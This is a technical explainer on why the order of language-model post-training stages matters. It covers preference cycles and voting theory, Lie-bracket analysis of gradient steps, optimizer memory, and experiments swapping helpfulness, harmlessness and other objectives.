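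A cutoff of 0.25 is much too high to be realistic, but reinforcement learning has a milder version of the same problem. GRPO can only reward responses that the model writes. If the model writes eight responses to a prompt, a response with a probability of 1% will be missing about 92% of the time. An early stage that makes a response rare can therefore prevent a later stage from making it common again.

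This favors the objective that comes first, while a fixed reference favors the one that comes last. Predicting which objective will benefit from the order of the stages requires knowing how the stages work.

### Testing the prediction

Tamine and colleagues tested how far real training departs from the theorem. They used UltraFeedback, a public data set of prompts with several scored responses each, and split it by prompt source into nine subsets, including ShareGPT, TruthfulQA and four parts of the FLAN collection. For each prompt, they treated the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

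They used four small models from different families: SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5. The smallest had 135 million parameters. They trained each model with IPO on sets of three, six and nine sources, in three orders per set, one of which was the exact reverse of another. After every stage, they picked the checkpoint that did best on held-out examples from the current source and used it as both the starting point and the reference model for the next stage.

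To compare two finished models, they took 512 held-out pairs of responses. For each pair j, they computed the model's preference gap,

G(j) = log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)

and defined the distance d between two models as the average absolute difference between their gaps. They then trained the same model R times in one fixed order, changing only the random seed. The retraining floor is the average distance between those runs:

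d_floor = 2/(R(R − 1)) · Σ_{r<r′} d( G_r, G_r′ )

With three runs, the floor is the mean of three distances. The ratio of the distance between two orders to this floor is 1 when changing the order moved the model as much as retraining alone did.

The ratio was at most 2 in all 36 comparisons, which covered four models, three sets of sources and three pairs of orders. A repeat with DPO on the two smallest models gave similar results.

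This supports the theorem as an approximation, but a ratio of 2 is still compatible with a real order effect. If order effects and random variation add up like independent errors, the order effect is about 1.7 times as large as the random variation. Random variation can also be large. In a separate experiment on SmolLM, retraining alone changed the preference gap by up to 0.6 on average with three sources and 0.9 with nine. These changes multiply or divide the odds between the two responses by about 1.8 and 2.5, respectively.

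The nine sources were also unlikely to conflict because, although their prompts differed, the same scoring system chose the preferred responses in all of them. The experiment therefore tested the order of data sources without setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Tamine and colleagues also compared training on the sources in sequence with training on all of them together, again using SmolLM. The preferred response differed between the two methods on only 1.3% to 3.0% of held-out pairs. The difference could in theory be large, since training on two identical data sets in sequence would apply the same factor twice, while pooling them would apply it once. The small difference suggests that training on one source had little effect on how the model handled the others' prompts.

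Averaging absolute differences can also hide a consistent shift on one topic. Suppose that 20 of the 512 pairs offer a choice between a full answer and a cautious one to a medical question, and that retraining moves every gap by 1, up or down at random. Changing the order also moves every gap by 1, but it moves all 20 medical gaps towards caution. The ratio is exactly 1, so order appears to make no difference, even though the odds of a cautious answer have risen by a factor of 2.7 on every medical question. Averaging the signed differences within each topic would reveal the shift, because the medical average would be 1 for the change of order and usually close to 0 for retraining.

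The distance is also a weak guide to what a model would write, because it compares probabilities for fixed responses, and a model might rarely produce either response in a pair.

### When scores add up, cycles give no power

The exact procedure treats the logarithm of each factor in the theorem as a score and adds up the scores. A group that decides by adding up its members' utilities works the same way. Because each option's total is fixed, the group's preferences can't form a cycle that someone could exploit.

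Suppose three objectives rank responses A, B and C in the same cycle as the three voters in the previous section. Each objective multiplies the probability of its first choice by 4, its second by 2 and its last by 1. Every response is therefore multiplied by 8 in total, and after rescaling, the model returns to its original probabilities whatever the order of the stages. With the same rankings, a committee chair could have made any of the three options win by choosing the order of the votes. The effect of a vote depends on which option is currently winning, while an exact training stage applies the same factors whatever the model's current probabilities. Exact training therefore has no counterpart to McKelvey's chain of votes, in which each proposal defeats the one before.

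This comparison between agendas and training stages is an inference from the formulas. Existing research applies voting theory mainly to a different question, how training combines the judgments of people who disagree. Even there, *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that differences between voting and RLHF affect how voting theorems apply. For example, Halpern and colleagues point out that a trained model has to generalize to prompts and responses that nobody has judged.

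*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how adding scores resolves a cycle in majority preferences. Of 23 people, 4 rank three options A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A. Majorities prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8, so in a series of two-way votes, the option that enters last wins. The Borda count instead gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.

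Halpern and colleagues explain that standard reward models behave much like the Borda count. Training usually assumes that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the trained rewards rank responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. In the example, if every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, C gets the highest reward regardless of the order of the comparisons.

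As in a committee, leaving out an option can still change the winner. B beats C by 13 to 10 and gets the higher reward if the developer never shows anyone A. Halpern and colleagues also report that adding near-copies of an existing response can change the rewards of other responses.

Chance can also affect the outcome when two responses are nearly tied. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that when two responses should have equal rewards, random variation in training will probably give one a slightly higher reward. If the KL penalty is weak, the policy can end up choosing that response almost every time.

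### Training against the current model

The factors are no longer fixed when the model generates its own training data. Chen, He and colleagues show this for IPO, where each stage multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate, which is how often people prefer it to the responses it is compared with. The factor is fixed if those other responses come from a fixed collection, but if they come from the current model, it depends on what earlier stages trained the model to write.

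Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time, and the model starts by giving all three with equal probability. One training stage quadruples the weight of B. Another doubles a response's weight for every 20 percentage points of its win rate against the current model's output.

If the comparison stage comes first, all three responses have a win rate of 50%, so it changes nothing. The other stage then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17. If the comparison stage comes second, the model already writes mostly B. A now wins 70% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 30%, and the final probabilities are 0.31, 0.62 and 0.08. A's final probability is almost twice as high in this order because A beats B, and B is more common when the comparisons take place.

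Chen, He and colleagues prove that if preferences strengthen with distance in a ranking, so that people prefer the first response to the third at least as strongly as to the second, IPO keeps the responses in the right order whichever ones are compared, though the sizes of the factors can still change. Without that condition, the order can depend on which responses are compared, even when the preferences contain no cycle. For any number of responses above two, there are preferences for which the choice of comparisons can put the best response in any position except last.

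With a cycle, repeated training may never settle. Suppose each majority in a three-way cycle is ½ + a, a share λ of the comparison responses comes from the current model, and s is the strength of each update. Chen, He and colleagues prove that the policy keeps oscillating, unless it starts exactly at the balance point, if

α² + a²s²λ²/3 > 1

where α again measures how closely the reference follows the current model. If the reference is always the latest model, α is 1 and any use of the model's own responses is enough. With weaker updates and a reference closer to the original model, they prove that the policy instead converges to a single point from any start. This makes the starting checkpoint irrelevant in the long run, but not the order of the objectives. If each objective trains until it settles, the last one determines the result.

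They also ran these updates on human ratings from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA data set. To create preferences that might cycle, they compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality. After filtering, they had 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 that fit the well-behaved pattern above. In the cyclic cases, the swings were larger on average with stronger updates and with references closer to the current model. They simulated the formula on four responses at a time and did not use a language model.

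*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) simulated training on three responses in a cycle, where majorities of 90%, 90% and 80% preferred each response to the next. Repeated DPO moved from one near-certain response to another, because each round switched to a response that beat the previous favorite. Repeated IPO cycled too. Liu and colleagues treat this as a failure to converge. It also implies that whoever decides when to stop training can decide which response the model favors, much as a committee chair can decide the outcome of a series of votes by choosing when to end it.

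Nash learning from human feedback attempts to remove the problem by treating training as a game between two policies and looking for one that wins at least half its comparisons against any other. In the simulation, that policy gives the three responses probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. The average of all the models produced during training often approaches such a solution even when the latest model does not. But *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that using this average would mean storing and running every past model, so it matters whether the final one converges. Liu and colleagues prove that their method converges if each step is exact and the solution gives some probability to every response the initial model can produce. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence with high probability for a method equivalent to online IPO,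 but also finds a possible limit to its stability. If the solution is unique and training reaches it, the resulting policy does not depend on the route taken.

It is unclear how often any of this affects real language models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, in a mathematical model of annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. But cycles were very rare in the real elections described earlier. A cycle would also have little effect if it involved only responses that the model almost never writes. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, repeated IPO fell behind the other methods and the model's responses quickly grew longer. This shows that the method was unstable, but it is not evidence that the model was moving around a cycle of preferences.

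### Strict priorities and gates

Developers may also want order to matter. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that a model should meet a standard of harmlessness or honesty before training makes it more helpful. Training first optimizes the primary objective, then the secondary one, without letting the primary fall below a threshold. Swapping the two priorities can change the result. The rule resembles List's priority to the past, under which earlier decisions limit later ones, although the paper does not make that comparison.

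They argue that these steps can't feasibly be carried out literally for language models, because the approach's mathematical guarantees do not hold for such large and irregular problems. They put the priority into the data instead. In each training pair, the preferred response is the more harmless one, or the more helpful one if the two are equally harmless. The model then learns both objectives in a single stage. If that stage were exact and used the latest model as its reference, it would contribute a fixed factor like any other stage, so its place in the sequence would not matter.

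Developers can also place tests between stages and continue only with the checkpoints that pass. Whether the order of the tests matters depends on the kind of test. Suppose four checkpoints have these scores:

| Checkpoint | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 |
| Q | 80 | 75 |
| R | 70 | 85 |
| S | 60 | 90 |

With fixed pass marks of 65 for helpfulness and 70 for harmlessness, Q and R pass in either order. Order matters if the developer instead keeps the best two on one measure and then picks the better of those two on the other. Shortlisting on helpfulness leaves P and Q, and Q wins on harmlessness. Shortlisting on harmlessness leaves R and S, and R wins on helpfulness. The first measure has more influence because the developer drops the checkpoints that do worst on it before considering the other.

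Even fixed pass marks can produce order effects when training continues between the tests. A checkpoint might pass a harmlessness test and then lose some of its caution in a helpfulness stage. If the developer then tests only helpfulness, they will miss the loss. Repeating the harmlessness test on the final model would catch it.

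## Why do real training steps depend on their order?

Exact training stages can multiply the probability of each response by a fixed factor, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. Real training instead changes the network's parameters in many small steps, each starting where the last one ended. A step on one objective can therefore change the direction of the next step on another.

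### The gap between two steps

Here θ is the full list of parameters. The gradient g of an objective's loss measures how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian H measures how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes, which is the curvature of the loss. Each step of gradient descent, the simplest training method, moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size.

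Suppose a developer takes one step on objective A and then one on objective B, starting from θ₀. The first step moves the parameters by −ηg_A. This changes B's gradient from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A, because the Hessian converts a small move into a change of gradient. After the second step, the parameters are

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

In the opposite order they are

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − ηg_B − ηg_A + η²H_A g_B

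Subtracting one from the other gives

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

with every gradient and Hessian measured at θ₀. The expression in parentheses is the Lie bracket of the two training directions. The error in the formula shrinks with the cube of the step size, so for small steps the formula is very accurate.

The bracket is zero if neither step changes the other objective's gradient, for example because the two objectives depend on separate parameters. Even if the two gradients are at right angles, as they can nearly be in DPO, a step on A can still change B's gradient, so the bracket may not be zero.

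### One parameter and two targets

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. Objective A has the loss ½(θ − 1)², which pulls θ towards +1, and objective B has the loss ½(θ + 1)², which pulls it towards −1. Both losses have a curvature of 1.

A step on A moves the parameter to 0.1. B's gradient there is 1.1, so a step on B then moves the parameter back by 0.11, to −0.01. The opposite order ends at +0.01. The formula gives the same gap between the two endpoints, 0.01 × (−1 − 1) = −0.02.

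| Schedule | Final value if A comes first | Final value if B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| One step each | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Twenty steps on one, then twenty on the other | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| Forty single steps, alternating | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Each step moves the parameter a tenth of the remaining distance to its target, so about 12% of the distance is left after twenty steps. Training on A first brings the parameter to 0.88, which is 1.88 away from B's target. Training on B then leaves 12% of that distance, so the parameter ends at −0.77.

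Training on a weighted sum of the two losses would settle at the same point if the weights were 0.11 for A and 0.89 for B. Reversing the order of the stages swaps these weights. Every value between −1 and +1 is Pareto optimal, so the order determines the balance between A and B without making the model worse overall. The schedule matters just as much. After twenty steps on A, six steps on B bring the parameter back to almost exactly zero.

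In general, if the targets are t_A and t_B, and the stages leave fractions q_A and q_B of the distance to their targets, then

θ_AB − θ_BA = (1 − q_A)(1 − q_B)(t_B − t_A)

*Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) derives a corresponding result for quadratic losses with many parameters. The gap is large only when the targets are far apart and both stages make substantial progress towards them. The Lie bracket can't be scaled up to predict the size of the gap. Treating twenty steps of 0.1 as one step of 2 would give a gap of 8, but the actual gap is about 1.5.

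Training differs from the committee votes described earlier in where it can lead. Suppose the ideal budgets of Ana, Ben and Cleo were the targets of three objectives, with each loss equal to half the squared distance from its target. Each small gradient step would then move the budget part of the way straight towards one target. Starting from (2, 2), these steps could never leave the triangle formed by the three ideals, whereas a series of majority votes led far outside it. A developer could still reach almost any point inside the triangle by choosing the schedule.

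In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that the language models Llama-3-8B and Pythia-1B, when trained with SFT and DPO in sequence, also tended to favor whichever objective came last. They proved, for a simplified model, that with some pairs of data sets the weighted loss stays above its minimum by an amount that does not shrink to zero, however long the two stages run and whatever positive weights the developer gives the objectives. The proof covers specially constructed data, so it does not imply that every pair of objectives behaves this way. Their remedy, similar to the last row of the table, is to pick SFT or DPO at random at each step, with probabilities that reflect the desired balance. For Llama-3-8B, their methods raised the win rate on preference data by up to 31% over sequential training.

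Even a change of emphasis can have this effect. Rukhovich and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on fixed, equal amounts of English and Russian, giving one language a larger share for 4,000 steps and the other a larger share for the next 4,000. The model generally did better on the language it saw more of at the end and worse on the other. The changes in loss were small, about 0.004 to 0.035 on losses of around 3. Later changes of emphasis produced models that formed a clear Pareto front, but large changes early in training made the model worse.

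### Fixed targets and relative shifts

The last objective dominates in the one-parameter example because each objective has a fixed target. Suppose instead that training on A adds 1 to the parameter, wherever it starts, and training on B subtracts 1. Starting from 0, training on A and then B takes the parameter to 1 and back to 0, while the opposite order takes it to −1 and back to 0. The order doesn't affect the final value because the shifts add up.

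SFT is close to the first kind of objective because its examples set the same target whatever model the stage starts from. A reward with a KL penalty is the first kind if the reference policy is the original model, and the second kind if it is the latest model.

Suppose a helpfulness stage and a safety stage both affect how often a model refuses a certain request. With fixed targets, helpfulness training brings the refusal rate to 10% and safety training brings it to 60%. With relative shifts, helpfulness training divides the odds of refusal by four and safety training multiplies them by three.

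| Refusal rate at the start | Fixed targets, safety last | Fixed targets, helpfulness last | Relative shifts, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 16% |

A fixed-target stage that runs to completion erases the effects of the earlier stages and the starting point, while relative stages preserve them. Running the safety stage a second time changes nothing if its target is fixed, but triples the odds of refusal again if the stage is relative.

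Real stages fall between these extremes because they usually stop before they reach any target. When Bhandari and colleagues used DPO to train a model on harmlessness and then on helpfulness, the second stage reduced the average harmlessness margin by 24%. In the opposite order, the helpfulness margin fell by 69%. The first stage's effect partly survived in both cases. This could happen if the two stages made relative shifts in opposing directions, or if the second stage had a fixed target and stopped before reaching it.

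Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning fit the distinction better. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved a model's earlier abilities better than SFT, even when both performed similarly on the new task. Many policies can solve the same task, and reinforcement learning on the model's own responses favored those with a small KL divergence from the starting model, while SFT could end up arbitrarily far from it.

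*Retaining by Doing* (2025) traces the advantage to training on responses from the current model, so the KL penalty may not be the main reason for it. In its experiments, SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model being trained generated new examples for every epoch (each pass through the data). Generating them once from the initial model was not enough. The name of a training method is therefore a poor guide to whether it will override earlier training, since the source of the training responses also matters.

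The order of SFT and reinforcement learning can also affect quality. In *SRFT* (2025), models did worse on every reasoning benchmark when SFT came after reinforcement learning than when it came first. The paper proposes that reinforcement learning had left the model less able to learn from SFT. SFT, which trains on fixed targets, could also have overwritten earlier gains, and the benchmark scores alone do not show which explanation is right.

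### When many solutions satisfy both objectives

The one-parameter example forces a compromise because no setting of the parameter satisfies both objectives. A network with billions of parameters may have many settings that do, and the starting point then helps determine which one training finds.

A linear model with three parameters x, y and z could have two objectives. Objective A is satisfied whenever x + y = 1, and objective B whenever y + z = 1. Both are satisfied at (0, 1, 0), at (1, 0, 1) and at every other point on the line through them. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) describes how training a linear model on one such task until its loss stops falling moves the parameters to the nearest point that solves the task.

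Starting from (0, 0, 0), training on A gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and training on B then gives (0.5, 0.75, 0.25). This satisfies B, but x + y is now 1.25, so A is no longer satisfied. The opposite order gives (0.25, 0.75, 0.5), which satisfies A and misses B by the same amount. Neither result is Pareto optimal, since other settings satisfy both objectives exactly. In this example, training in sequence lowers quality as well as changing the balance.

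If the developer keeps switching between the two, both orders converge to (⅓, ⅔, ⅓), the joint solution nearest to the starting point. From (1, 0, 0), both orders converge to (⅔, ⅓, ⅔). The result now depends on the starting point but not on the order. Any behavior that depends on x alone would differ between these two models, and further training on A or B would not correct the difference, because each model already has zero loss on both.

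### Predicting the better order in language models

The bracket describes a gap between parameters, but developers care about behavior. To connect the two, choose a loss E that measures the behavior of interest. The difference in E between the two orders is approximately

L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) ≈ η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. If the result is negative, training on A first gives the lower loss. In the one-parameter example, using A's own loss as E gives 0.01 × (−1) × (−2) = 0.02. This is positive, so A does better when it comes last.

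In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) used this score to predict the better training order for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each test used two sources of training data and a third dataset for measuring the loss. The SFT sources were task categories, and the DPO sources were parts of UltraFeedback. Sweeney computed a prediction before training, then trained the model in both orders to check it.

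| Training | Correct after one step per source | Correct after twenty steps per source |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 98.1% of 480 tests | 73.1% |
| DPO | 98.9% of 356 tests | 72.2% |

The predictions came from the starting model and stayed fixed, so they became less accurate as training moved away from it. In a separate set of 1,020 trials on Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy fell from 93.0% after one step per source to 81.5% after twenty and 65.3% after fifty, compared with 50% for guessing.

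Sweeney also ranked 85 programming languages as training sources for a model judged by its loss on Python. Trying every order was impossible, so the method scored each pair of languages and ranked each language by its total score, a form of the Borda count. With one training step per language, the resulting order did better than about 99% of 500 random orders, while ordering the languages by gradient size did better than 69%. Such a ranking makes sense only if the pairwise predictions rarely form cycles. In a smaller test with three sources at a time, only 1.5% of cases contained a cycle, mostly among pairs where order made little difference.

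These results are weaker evidence about a complete post-training run. The language-model experiments mostly trained two parts of the final layer, or about 1–2% of the parameters. When Sweeney extended training to the last eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy fell to 80.9%, from 92.0% for the final layer. The effects were also tiny. At a step size of 0.001, the average gap in loss between two orders of the final-layer training was about 0.0003. A method can predict the direction of such a gap very well even if the gap has no visible effect on what the model writes. The experiments also didn't set helpfulness against harmlessness, so they don't show how order affects that balance.

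### Optimizers with memory

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers commonly train language models with AdamW, which sets each step using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. When Sweeney trained with AdamW instead, the same predictions were right 57.1% of the time after twenty steps per source and 46.7% after fifty, close to guessing.

Sweeney (2026) explains in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that even momentum, a simple running average of gradients, makes the gap between two orders proportional to η instead of η². An early gradient stays in the average and affects every later step, so it has more influence on the measured result than a late one. In a 16-step example for AdamW, the first gradient has a weight of 0.815 in the final result, compared with 0.100 for the last.

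Momentum can reverse which objective is ahead. For the parameter pulled towards +1 and −1, suppose each step uses 90% of the previous average plus 10% of the new gradient. After one step on A and one on B, the parameter is at about +0.009, so the first objective is ahead. After twenty steps on each, it is at about −0.63, and the last objective is ahead again. If the developer clears the average between the stages, the second stage starts without the first stage's gradients, and the gap returns to the order of η².

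Memory also affects the retraining floor, because a new random seed usually shuffles the data differently. Sweeney compared two mixtures of mathematics and code for fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B, with 25 shuffles of each. At the highest of the three learning rates reported, shuffling alone could reverse the apparent winner in 43.7% of comparisons between single runs. It could similarly reverse the result of an experiment that trains each order of objectives only once.

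### From two steps to a whole stage

Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis perspective*, derived the smooth path that a series of separate gradient steps approximately follows. For one step on each of two tasks, this path includes a correction proportional to the Lie bracket of the tasks' gradients. Dherin conjectured that a nonzero bracket may be linked to catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities during new training, but ran no experiments.

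Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested the conjecture on small image classifiers. Each network learned task A and then trained on task B for roughly 370 to 470 steps. Kwapong measured the bracket's size four times in the first twenty steps on B and used rank correlation to check how well it ranked the runs by how much of A they would forget. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean no relationship. To avoid using A's data during training on B, Kwapong stored a short summary of A's gradient and its main directions of curvature.

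The comparison was with the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that measures how far the parameters have moved, giving more weight to those that matter for A. Each cell below covers 100 runs.

| Data and network | Slow forgetting: bracket | Slow forgetting: EWC | Fast forgetting: bracket | Fast forgetting: EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
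| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, pretrained features | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small network | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The bracket predicted forgetting well when the network had learned A thoroughly and forgot it slowly, losing about 1% of accuracy on average. When forgetting was fast, the parameters soon moved so far that the stored summary no longer described A's loss. A bracket computed with A's data did better on MNIST (0.69) and the pretrained CIFAR-10 features (0.81), but worse on Fashion-MNIST (0.67). Measuring the loss on A again gave 0.81 to 0.84 on all three, so a developer who still has the data has little reason to use the bracket to predict forgetting.

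The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to post-training. The small network reached only 78% accuracy on its tasks. In the slow setting, A's remaining gradient was 94% as large as B's, compared with 4–7% in the networks that had learned A well. Much of the damage came from moving directly up this remaining slope, which the bracket does not measure. Post-training stages for language models also often end before the loss reaches a minimum, so the bracket could fail there in the same way. Kwapong did not test this, and used only small networks and plain gradient descent.

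Kwapong also found that forgetting and the order effect were almost the same. Forgetting is the rise in A's loss during training on B, and the order effect is the gap in A's loss between the two orders. Both measures ranked the runs in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong notes that this is close to true by construction. If training on A last brings the network near A's optimum regardless of what came before, the gap between the orders is just the rise in A's loss when B comes second.

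That condition did not hold in Bhandari and colleagues' HH-RLHF experiments, where harmlessness training achieved less after helpfulness training than it did on the original model. Measuring forgetting in one run would therefore not have shown which order was better for harmlessness.

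## What happens when two objectives are swapped or mixed?

A later training stage can override earlier stages by pulling the model towards a fixed target, or it can add its own shift to the earlier ones. Training on the same two objectives in both orders helps show which happens. Bhandari and colleagues did this for four pairs of objectives.

### Four pairs in both orders

Every run began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Bhandari and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network and trains small matrices added to it. These matrices had about 1% as many parameters as the full model. Each run had two DPO stages, each with one pass through its data.

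HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two collections of human preferences, each provided a helpfulness objective and a harmlessness objective. Many harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe response, which gives a much stronger training signal. HelpSteer2 provided ratings of verbosity (how detailed a response is) and coherence (how well organized it is), and UltraFeedback provided ratings of instruction following and honesty.

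The scores below again give the percentage of held-out pairs on which training shifted the odds towards the preferred response. The tests only measured the probabilities the model gave to existing responses, so a harmlessness score of 95 doesn't mean that 95% of the replies the model writes would be harmless.

| Data set | Objective | Final score if trained first | Final score if trained last |
|---|---|---|---|
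| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 84.1 | 86.0 |

On HelpSteer2, the balance moved towards whichever attribute was trained last. On the two safety data sets, harmlessness scored slightly higher when it was trained first, so the model trained in that order scored higher on both measures.

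UltraFeedback is a weak test of whether training order matters because its two objectives, honesty and instruction following, reward much the same responses. Training on honesty alone raised the instruction-following score to 85.8, slightly more than the 85.1 from training on instruction following itself.

### Large forgetting with a small order effect

None of these gaps between orders exceeds four points, although the changes within a run were often much larger. For example, the 69% fall in helpfulness on HH-RLHF took the average margin from 0.731 to 0.228. (The margin is β times the change in the log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one.) Yet the run that trained helpfulness last ended with a helpfulness margin of 0.283, only 0.055 higher.

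The two orders produced such similar results because harmlessness training reduced helpfulness by about the same amount whether it came first or second. It lowered the margin by 0.508 when applied to the original model and by 0.503 after helpfulness training.

The theorem of Tamine and colleagues predicts this pattern because, under its conditions, each stage contributes a fixed amount to the margin. The final margin should then equal the sum of the margins that the two stages would produce separately on the original model. Bhandari and colleagues did not compare the final margin with this sum, but their figures allow it. For helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the sum is 0.731 − 0.508, or about 0.22.

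| Data set | Objective | Sum of separate effects | Final margin if trained first | Final margin if trained last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
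| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

All 16 final margins lie within about 27% of the sum. If the last stage had erased the first stage's effect, the helpfulness margin on HH-RLHF would have ended at about −0.51 when harmlessness came last and 0.73 when helpfulness came last. These DPO stages therefore behaved much more like shifts from the existing margin than moves to a fixed one.

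This doesn't prove that the theorem's conditions held, because short stages give roughly the same result in either order, whatever their targets, and the HH-RLHF stages lasted only about 281 steps each. Longer stages might interact more.

Averages can also hide changes in individual pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs moved toward the preferred response. The largest losses came in the quarter of pairs where the model had favored the preferred response most strongly. On UltraFeedback, the corresponding quarter gained the most from the second stage. Bhandari and colleagues tracked pairs from one stage to the next but did not compare the two finished models pair by pair, so two orders with similar averages could still favor different responses to many prompts.

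### What a single seed leaves open

Bhandari and colleagues used only one random seed, so these gaps can't be compared with the variation that comes from retraining with a different seed. The figures therefore don't establish either that order has an effect or that it is harmless.

The size of the test sets adds some uncertainty. A score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points on the 1,000 held-out pairs and about 2.4 on the 422 coherence pairs. Scoring both orders on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise than these figures suggest, but it doesn't remove the variation between training runs.

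All four gaps on the two safety data sets favor training on harmlessness first, but this is only a slight hint. If each gap were an independent coin toss, all four would point the same way one time in eight. The gaps aren't independent, because each model supplies two of the scores, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Each run fit on a single GPU with 48 GB of memory, so repeating both orders with several seeds should be feasible.

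### Gradients at right angles

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether forgetting happens because the second objective pushes the parameters in the opposite direction to the first. They compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage and found them, on average, nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The averages for the eight runs ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, or angles of 90.4 to 88.4 degrees.

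Taken at face value, this rules out direct opposition between the objectives in the trained parameters. Forgetting could still come from changes in curvature, which the Lie bracket measures, or from the model drifting after training stops using the first objective's data.

But the cosine was also near zero when one objective clearly helped the other. During honesty training on UltraFeedback, the instruction-following margin rose from 8.2 to 15.1, and the average cosine was +0.004. During helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the harmlessness margin fell from 0.93 to 0.71, and the average cosine was −0.004. Because the cosine barely differs between these cases, it does little to explain why forgetting occurs.

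Noise may explain this. A gradient computed from a small batch depends heavily on which examples are in it. Suppose the part that reflects the whole data set makes up a tenth of each gradient's length. Even if those parts strongly opposed each other for the two objectives, with a cosine of −0.7, the measured cosine between the full gradients would be only about −0.007.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that the second stage changed the LoRA parameters in a direction at right angles to the parameter vector left by the first stage. This is even weaker evidence. LoRA normally starts with random numbers in half of its matrices, and for matrices of this size, those numbers alone form a vector with a length of about 48.9. After the first stage, the parameter vector had a length of 48.8 to 49.4 in all eight runs. The second stage's change was therefore probably being compared with a mostly random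 vector, so a right angle would be expected. Bhandari and colleagues treat these measurements as suggestive and note that they depend on how LoRA scales its matrices.

### Alternating between objectives

A developer who swaps two stages still has to put one of them last. Training on both objectives together, or switching between them often, avoids this.

The proof by Fernando and colleagues that training in sequence can leave a lasting gap shows why this matters. It covers DPO followed by SFT, in a model with one parameter, θ, and one training example for each objective. After simplification, the two losses are

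DPO loss = log(1 + e^(5 + θ/2))

SFT loss = log(1 + e^(−θ/2))

The DPO loss falls as θ decreases, while the SFT loss falls as θ increases. The equally weighted average of the two losses is lowest at θ = −5. Starting from θ = 0, a long enough DPO stage takes θ below −10, and an equally long SFT stage then brings it back to 0 or higher, where the average loss is at least 0.25 above its minimum. Making both stages longer doesn't close this gap, because SFT keeps increasing θ after it passes −5.

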